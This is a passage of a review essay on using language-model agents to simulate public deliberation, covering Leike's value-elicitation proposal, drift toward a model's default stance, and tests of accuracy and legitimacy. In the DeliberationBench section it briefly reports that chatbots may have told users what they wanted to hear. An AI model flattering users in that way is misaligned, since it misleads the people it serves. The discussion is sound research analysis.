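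Extended reasoning has not helped much so far. It brought no gain in *SimBench*, and in the security study GPT-5 scored 59.1 out of 100 with medium reasoning and 60.0 with minimal. One reason may be that capable models have trouble playing someone who is wrong. In the study by Proma and colleagues, reasoning models expressed less belief in the statements than people did, perhaps because two-thirds of the statements were false.

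Base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, may be a more promising remedy for over-convergence. Ziems and colleagues used base models because this further training tends to narrow the range of answers, but they tested them only on separate multiple-choice questions. No published study appears to have compared base models with assistants in a simulated deliberation. Mixing models from different companies also made agents less alike in Flechtner's groups, but greater variety at the start does not ensure realistic changes later.

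### Party loyalty and missing answers

People tend to process information in a way that leads to a conclusion they want, such as their own party's position. This is called motivated reasoning, and agents that lack it could be too easy to persuade in a simulated deliberation.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. In one, people read about an energy law, and those told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Across the versions of the four experiments, no model's opinions strongly followed the human pattern. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were much lower.

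The models in the main runs had no persona and therefore no party, which makes those runs an odd test of party loyalty. Some models were given demographic personas in one experiment, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, but the human pattern still did not appear. Asking models to explain their answers did not produce it either. The models are also fairly old, so these results are weak evidence about agents with rich profiles or about current models.

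Another of their results may matter more for deliberation. In two of the experiments, participants also rated the arguments for and against a policy. In versions where people found the arguments in favor relatively strong, they also tended to support the policy. The correlation across versions was 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. The models' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second, so their opinions followed their ratings of the arguments less closely. But people may judge arguments partly by whether they like the conclusion, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

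Many answers were also missing, and four of the five reasoning models answered too rarely in at least two of the experiments. Pate and colleagues interpret this as models opting out of certain questions, and how often answers were missing did depend on the information in the prompt. But reasoning models had also struggled to answer within a shorter length limit in preliminary tests, so some may have run out of space. Either problem would keep a member of a simulated group from contributing.

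### What a fair test would need

To test a repaired simulation fairly, researchers would have to build it before a real deliberation and then use it to predict each participant's answers to the final survey. They would also need to keep the design of the agents separate from the test, most importantly in three ways.

The topic should be new to the model. A model trained on debates about immigration may have learned where opinions on immigration usually end up, which would not help it with water prices. The European comparison suggests that rewording an old question is not enough.

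The test groups should also be new to the model, with none of their members' messages in the training data. Even one member's messages probably include replies to the others, which reveal what those people thought. Jarrett and colleagues handled this well by using different people and different questions for training and testing.

Researchers should settle the model, profiles and prompts before the outcome is published, because otherwise the model may have learned the outcome from its training data. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect (people's tendency to stay with the option already selected) in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model had learned the classic result in training.

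The test would also have to separate errors in the agents' starting opinions from errors in how discussion changes those opinions. Researchers could run every agent twice, once with the real first answer of the person it simulates and once without it. If only the run with the real answers predicts the final opinions, the profiles contain too little information about starting opinions. If both runs fail, better profiles of starting opinions won't be enough. To see whether richer profiles, training or stronger models added anything, researchers could compare the results with three baselines: agents given only demographic information, agents that write without seeing each other's messages, and a prediction that nobody changes their opinion.

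Deliberative Polls are a convenient place to do this because organizers already survey the participants in advance. The interviews could be much shorter than two hours. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. They paid each person $60 for the full interview and first round of surveys. Even at that rate, paying 526 participants, the number in America in One Room, would cost about $32,000.

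## Which mismatches would undermine value elicitation

### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike's *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) argues for using simulated deliberation to help decide how AI systems should behave. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time but was not writing for the company. The post is about decisions that affect every user, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell racist jokes or how it should answer questions about abortion. Technology companies mostly make these decisions alone, and Leike fears that commercial incentives will determine them if nothing changes.

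A minipublic could make such decisions instead, but it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. It could write general principles for a chatbot, but it couldn't judge each of the many examples that a company uses to train the chatbot on those principles. Leike therefore proposes to record some real deliberations and train a language model to imitate them:

1. Collect questions on which a chatbot's answer depends on values.
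2. Pay people with varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record what they say and decide. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a model to imitate each participant, given that participant's description.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model deliberate with different descriptions, then combine their conclusions through a compromise or a vote.

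Users who object to a ChatGPT answer could press a button beside it to start a simulated minipublic on whether the answer was appropriate. They could read the discussion or join it. If the minipublic disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into ChatGPT's training.

Leike describes the simulation as a cheap approximation of human decisions and wants people to take part in every important decision. The post also presents the idea as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a term Yudkowsky (2004) introduced for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. Leike's more modest version aims to represent the values people hold now, so someone would have to record new deliberations whenever those values change.

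The case for relying on such a simulation has three premises:

- What people would conclude after good deliberation should guide AI systems.
- A simulation can show what they would conclude.
- Its errors are small, or people can detect them.

### Should considered opinion guide AI?

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) defend a broad version of the first premise. They argue that the most powerful systems people create, which today are institutions such as governments and firms, must act to align the future with the will of humanity. Deliberation is probably a better guide to that will than an ordinary poll. Someone asked without warning in a poll how a chatbot should discuss abortion may never have thought about the different people who might raise the subject with it.

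One objection is that a democratic process can produce a silly or harmful result. Leike mentions Boaty McBoatface, which won a British online poll to name a research ship. The example is stronger evidence against quick votes than against deliberation, but a well-informed group can also make a bad decision.

A more serious difficulty is that there may be no single answer to what people would conclude. The answer can depend on how organizers settle disputes over the briefing, as at Shin-Kori, and on when they survey participants, since some of the opinion changes in America in One Room later faded. *DeliberationBench* adds that the Deliberative Poll is rooted in Western liberal democracy, and that people in Confucian or communitarian traditions may consider different influences on opinion desirable.

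These objections make considered opinion a fallible guide, but it still seems a better basis for most of these decisions than the views of a few employees. The objections do mean that a simulation's results should include how much the verdict varies with the briefing and the participants, since a single percentage would be too precise even if it came from real people.

### What each mismatch does to the verdict

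The tests so far are strong evidence against the second premise for ordinary models with short personas. They are less informative about Leike's design, which trains the model on recorded deliberations and gives it long personal descriptions. The closest test is probably by Jarrett and colleagues, whose trained agents critiqued draft statements but never talked to one another. Leike lists stereotypes and the difficulty of simulating a change of mind among the plan's weaknesses.

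Drift to the default stance would probably do the most damage. A company that wants the public's view of its chatbot would instead get the model's default stance, with apparent public approval. With the objection button, if similar models write the answer and simulate the minipublic, the minipublic will tend to uphold the answer. Human reviewers would see the case only if the minipublic disagreed, so they would be unlikely to find the error. Wali and Tayyab warn of a related problem, in which developers make the distortion permanent by training new models on distorted simulated opinions.

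Drift can reverse a majority even when it hardly changes the average. Suppose 100 people rate from 0 to 10 whether a chatbot should warn users about risks they didn't ask about, and that any rating above 5 counts as support. In a real deliberation, some of them would change places, but 60 percent would still be in favor at the end. In the simulation, the agents start with the right opinions, but the model's default stance is 3 and each agent moves 40 percent of the way towards it:

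new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (3 − old rating)

| | People | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporters | 25 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Mild supporters | 35 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Opponents | 40 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Average | | 5.15 | 4.29 |
| Share in favor | | 60% | 25% |

The average falls by less than a point, but a clear majority in favor becomes a three-to-one majority against. A supporter with rating r ends up opposed if the agent moves more than (r − 5)/(r − 3) of the way to the default stance. This threshold is one-third for the mild supporters and two-thirds for the firm ones, so a majority that depends on mild supporters is easy to lose.

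Leike suggests changing the mix of participants to test whether the verdict is robust, but this check can mislead here. If 15 of the opponents were mild supporters instead, 75 percent would start in favor and still only 25 percent would end in favor. The verdict would look very robust because the participants' opinions had so little effect on it. With a default stance of 7, the original agents would end with 60 percent in favor, so the verdict would be right by luck.

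All six models in the Shin-Kori simulation by Jang and colleagues also reversed the majority, though not only through drift. When the prompts included each respondent's real first answer, five of the six ended with a majority for finishing the reactors. A designer could therefore have obtained either verdict from any of those five models by changing the prompt.

A change of opinion in the wrong direction is also very damaging, while a stable overshoot may be the least harmful mismatch. If agents move three times as far as people on every question in a calibration sample, and then move 2.1 points on a new question, an organizer can divide by three and estimate a human change of 0.7 points. Changing the sign would correct reversals in the same way only if the model reversed on every question. GPT-5.1 did not, so the organizer would have to know in advance which of the new answers were backwards.

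Even an overshoot can be corrected by rescaling only if it is stable, and most of Gemini's overshoot disappeared when the survey named the opposing party. Wali and Tayyab advise testing questions about political identity separately, because a model that does well on policy questions could pass an overall test and still fail on the identity questions. Rescaling also corrects only the average change, so it can't show which people changed their minds.

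If the agents' starting opinions are wrong, even a perfect simulation of the discussion would show what a different population would conclude. This mismatch is the easiest to detect, because researchers can compare the agents' opinions with an ordinary survey. For a single question, it is also easy to repair by putting people's real answers into the prompts. But Leike wants simulations for huge numbers of questions that nobody has asked the public, so the personal descriptions have to contain enough information to predict opinions on new topics. Leike expected demographic details to be insufficient, and later tests of survey answers have confirmed this.

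If simulated agents' views vary less than real people's, the simulation can erase a minority without changing which side has more supporters. How much this matters depends on how the organizer combines the agents' views. One method Leike considers is quadratic voting, in which a person gets n votes on a question by spending n² credits. It lets people who care a lot about a question outvote a larger group that cares little.

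Suppose seven people mildly favor a rule and each buy one vote for 1 credit, while three people whom the rule would seriously harm each buy three votes for 9 credits. The rule fails by nine votes to seven. If the discussion turns the agents representing those three into mild opponents who buy one vote each, the rule passes by seven votes to three. The voting system was supposed to protect the minority, but it can't if the agents lose the minority's strong feelings before they vote. A compromise has the same problem, because agents won't accommodate an objection that none of them still holds.

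If agents change their opinions without hearing one another, they have not deliberated, whatever the transcript looks like. Their output could still be useful if it showed what people conclude after careful private thought, because in the simplest version of Leike's human deliberations, participants work alone and someone combines their written opinions. The tests so far don't show that it does. Leike also expects discussion to matter because it teaches people which compromises others could accept. Agents that ignore one another can't learn that, and they can't show how a verdict would change if, say, more nurses had been in the room.

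Finally, a correct verdict without meta-consensus is hard to apply to new cases. Suppose an AI system learns that a town voted to keep its main street open to cars. Unless it also learns that access to the pharmacy decided the vote, it can't tell that a free shuttle might change the result. This is a large gap for value elicitation because an AI system will constantly face situations that no group has discussed.

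### Would anyone notice the errors?

Leike considers several ways to measure the simulation's quality, including asking participants in the recorded deliberations how well the model represents them. They could spot an agent that misstates their opinions, but they may not know what they would have concluded about a question they never discussed. Publishing the transcripts would also help, though a good transcript is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind for the reasons given.

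The measure that Leike thinks comes closest to what matters is agreement with the decisions of real minipublics. It is also the most expensive. If a simulation gives the wrong verdict on a share e of all questions, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen checks is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A simulation with an error rate of 14 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 checks in a row. So even after 20 passes, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, or 140,000 wrong verdicts on a million questions. To bring the plausible error rate down to 1 percent, the simulation would have to pass about 300 checks in a row, which would cost $60 million at $200,000 per minipublic.

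Sealed monologues and groups with opposite starting opinions can reveal drift or a lack of influence between agents without the expense of human participants. A simulation that fails these controls isn't ready for an expensive human test, though passing them doesn't guarantee that it behaves like people.

The human checks also need to include unusual questions. Leike expects the model to do worse on rare opinions and on situations unlike its training data, and advises against relying heavily on simulated democracy for important decisions. If an organizer mostly checks familiar questions, the measured error rate will be too low. The third premise is therefore plausible for errors that an easy control can expose, but much less plausible for rare errors on unfamiliar questions.

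### Should a simulation copy human faults?

Resemblance to human groups, the standard used so far, may be the wrong one. Jang and colleagues distinguish between judging a simulation by how closely it resembles real discussion and judging it by how close it comes to a balanced and inclusive exchange of reasons. The goal of value elicitation is to learn what people would conclude after good deliberation. Deliberation has failed if like-minded people talk one another into extreme positions or a fifth of the members never speak, so a simulation used for value elicitation should not reproduce these patterns.

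This argument is strong. Organizers of Deliberative Polls already try to prevent such faults, and a simulation could go further. Leike suggests that designers could make agents more willing than ordinary people to compromise, or to talk with groups they would normally avoid. Quadratic voting would also be easier to run, because a designer can prevent agents from secretly trading votes, as people might. So the absence of group polarization in a simulation is not in itself a fault for value elicitation.

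However, someone still has to tell an ideal result from one that is merely different. Anyone can check a calculator's answers, and the card puzzle has a known solution, so it was clear when agents had agreed on the wrong cards. Questions of value have no known answers to check against. If the agents don't start with people's opinions, respond to arguments as people do or reach people's conclusions, there is no reason to trust their verdict. They might represent a wiser public or just express the model's own opinions.

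Removing a fault can also remove part of what the simulation is supposed to represent. Leike acknowledges that more cooperative agents would be less faithful to the people they stand for. An agent that readily compromises about its religion doesn't represent a person who never would. Making the agents better informed raises a similar problem, because education tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge.

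An idealized simulation therefore needs to match people in some respects. Researchers could check that the agents start with the opinions of particular people and respond to single arguments roughly as those people do. They could also test whether removing a fault changes simulated groups as it changes human ones. For example, a facilitator and rules kept like-minded Finnish groups from polarizing. If they had the same effect on simulated groups, that would be some reason to trust the simulation when it removes a fault that no human event can remove. Agents that never polarize would not provide this evidence.

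People could also read the verdict and the reasons for it, then say whether they accept it. Their approval would be some evidence for the verdict, especially if they were free to reject it, but it might show only that the model's reasons were persuasive.

### Different uses need different matches

Most other uses of simulated deliberation need less than value elicitation does.

| Use | What has to match | What matters less |
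|---|---|---|
| Predicting a verdict | Starting opinions, opinion change and, if minorities count, the spread | The style of the discussion |
| Rehearsing an event | Where people get stuck and how they respond to a change of format | The exact final percentages |
| Surfacing arguments | The range of reasons people would give | How many agents hold each view |

Errors in a rehearsal do fairly little harm because the real event follows, but they can still mislead the organizer. If the agents agree too easily, the organizer may not train moderators for a deadlock.

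Surfacing arguments is probably the most promising of these uses. In Jang and colleagues' tests, agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over a debate. Readers can also ignore an argument they find weak, but they can't tell from a percentage alone whether it is wrong. To make the material usable, Jang and colleagues recommend an overview of the positions and reasons, along with ways to trace how each view developed and to compare different runs.

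They also say that they could not evaluate this use because their human data recorded opinions, not arguments. A direct test would compare the simulated arguments with those from a real assembly. If the assembly raised 40 arguments and the simulation produced 30 of them, it would cover 75 percent. Researchers would also have to check who raised the missing ten, because 75 percent would be a poor result if all ten came from disabled participants in a debate about transport.

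Flechtner makes a similar distinction between tools that extend human reasoning and agents whose own conclusions carry weight. In Flechtner's view, the evidence allows language models to be used as tools but does not justify treating them as autonomous deliberators. In practice, people can start treating a tool as a deliberator. An official who asks for a list of arguments may also notice that 80 percent of the agents favored one option and give that figure weight, so it would be safer not to show it.

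### If the simulation were perfectly accurate

Even if a simulation always predicted exactly what a real minipublic would decide, there would be an objection to letting it decide, because a democratic procedure does more than identify the preferred option. A perfect election forecast would not entitle a government to cancel the election. Voters give the winner authority by voting, and they can later take it away. Participants in a deliberation can refuse a compromise, demand a reason from an opponent or change the question, and they could do none of this if a prediction of their verdict replaced the deliberation.

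Leike's plan also wouldn't give people equal influence. The people in the recorded deliberations would affect many later verdicts, while most others would have almost no effect. Leike acknowledges this and calls legitimacy a major drawback, because the public doesn't take part and would depend on technology that few people understand. If a verdict turned out badly, engineers could adjust the system, but there would be no person who had made the decision and could answer for it.

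*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) criticizes simulated deliberative democracy as a technocratic approach that hands deliberation to AI systems. Chalkidis thinks such ideas are inevitable when the same companies develop the models, reflect on their effects and make the policy. This criticism is a little unfair to the original plan, which starts with human deliberations and can send disputed cases back to people. Even so, the company could choose the questions, the participants and the voting rule, any of which can change the verdict.

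The best defense of the plan is that, for the details of a chatbot's behavior, a simulated minipublic would usually replace a decision by employees, not a public vote. Even an imperfect consultation might be an improvement, as long as nobody presents it as the public's decision. This defense weakens as the stakes rise. Leike expects AI systems to help decide which research to pursue and which drugs are safe enough to approve, and the people affected by such decisions have a much stronger claim to take part.

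Real citizens could reduce the problem by deciding which questions a simulation may settle, how people can appeal and when its permission ends. This would give the simulation some public authority, though the permission would be meaningful only if citizens knew the simulation's error rates. Citizens could also set general principles and leave only their application to the model. Chalkidis describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults helped write such principles. The resulting model was less socially biased on many measures than one that followed its developer's own principles. With this approach, the model doesn't have to predict what anyone would conclude, but it still has to interpret the principles in each case.

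### Real people in conversation with a model

Another way to make reflection cheaper is to keep the people and simulate only their discussion partner. *DeliberationBench* shows what this might look like, although its purpose was to judge whether chatbots influence users in a desirable way. It had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Most of the conversations were about policy proposals, drawn from a set of 65 used in earlier Deliberative Polls on topics such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent between six and seven messages.

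About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 points on the AI questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average changes tended to follow those in the original polls. A control group that talked about travel showed no such pattern, but it was only a third as large as the group that discussed policy, so a weak relationship would have been harder to detect.

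The conversations did not match the original polls on disagreement, however. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on average in the polls but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the conversations. The overall spread of opinion rose, but the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). *DeliberationBench* suggests that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which an opponent in a small group is less likely to do, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

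These conversations avoid several of the worst mismatches. Participants start with their own opinions and respond to arguments themselves, so there is no need to predict their responses with a persona. They can also reject the model's reasoning. Ten minutes per person is far too long for millions of questions, but it is much shorter than a weekend event.

The model's default stance could still affect the result by influencing which arguments people hear. Comparing several models might not reveal this, because all six influenced people in very similar ways. *DeliberationBench* also warns that similar changes of opinion don't prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons. It advises developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. A model could sometimes inform people better than a Deliberative Poll did. Polls also go out of date, and the experiment left out immigration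 because too much had changed since the last poll on it.

Such conversations could also be used to check a simulation at a small fraction of the cost of a minipublic. Researchers could build an agent for each participant, give it the same conversation partner, and compare its change of opinion with the participant's. This would test how individual agents respond to arguments but not how they respond to one another, so the simulation would still need some tests against real groups.
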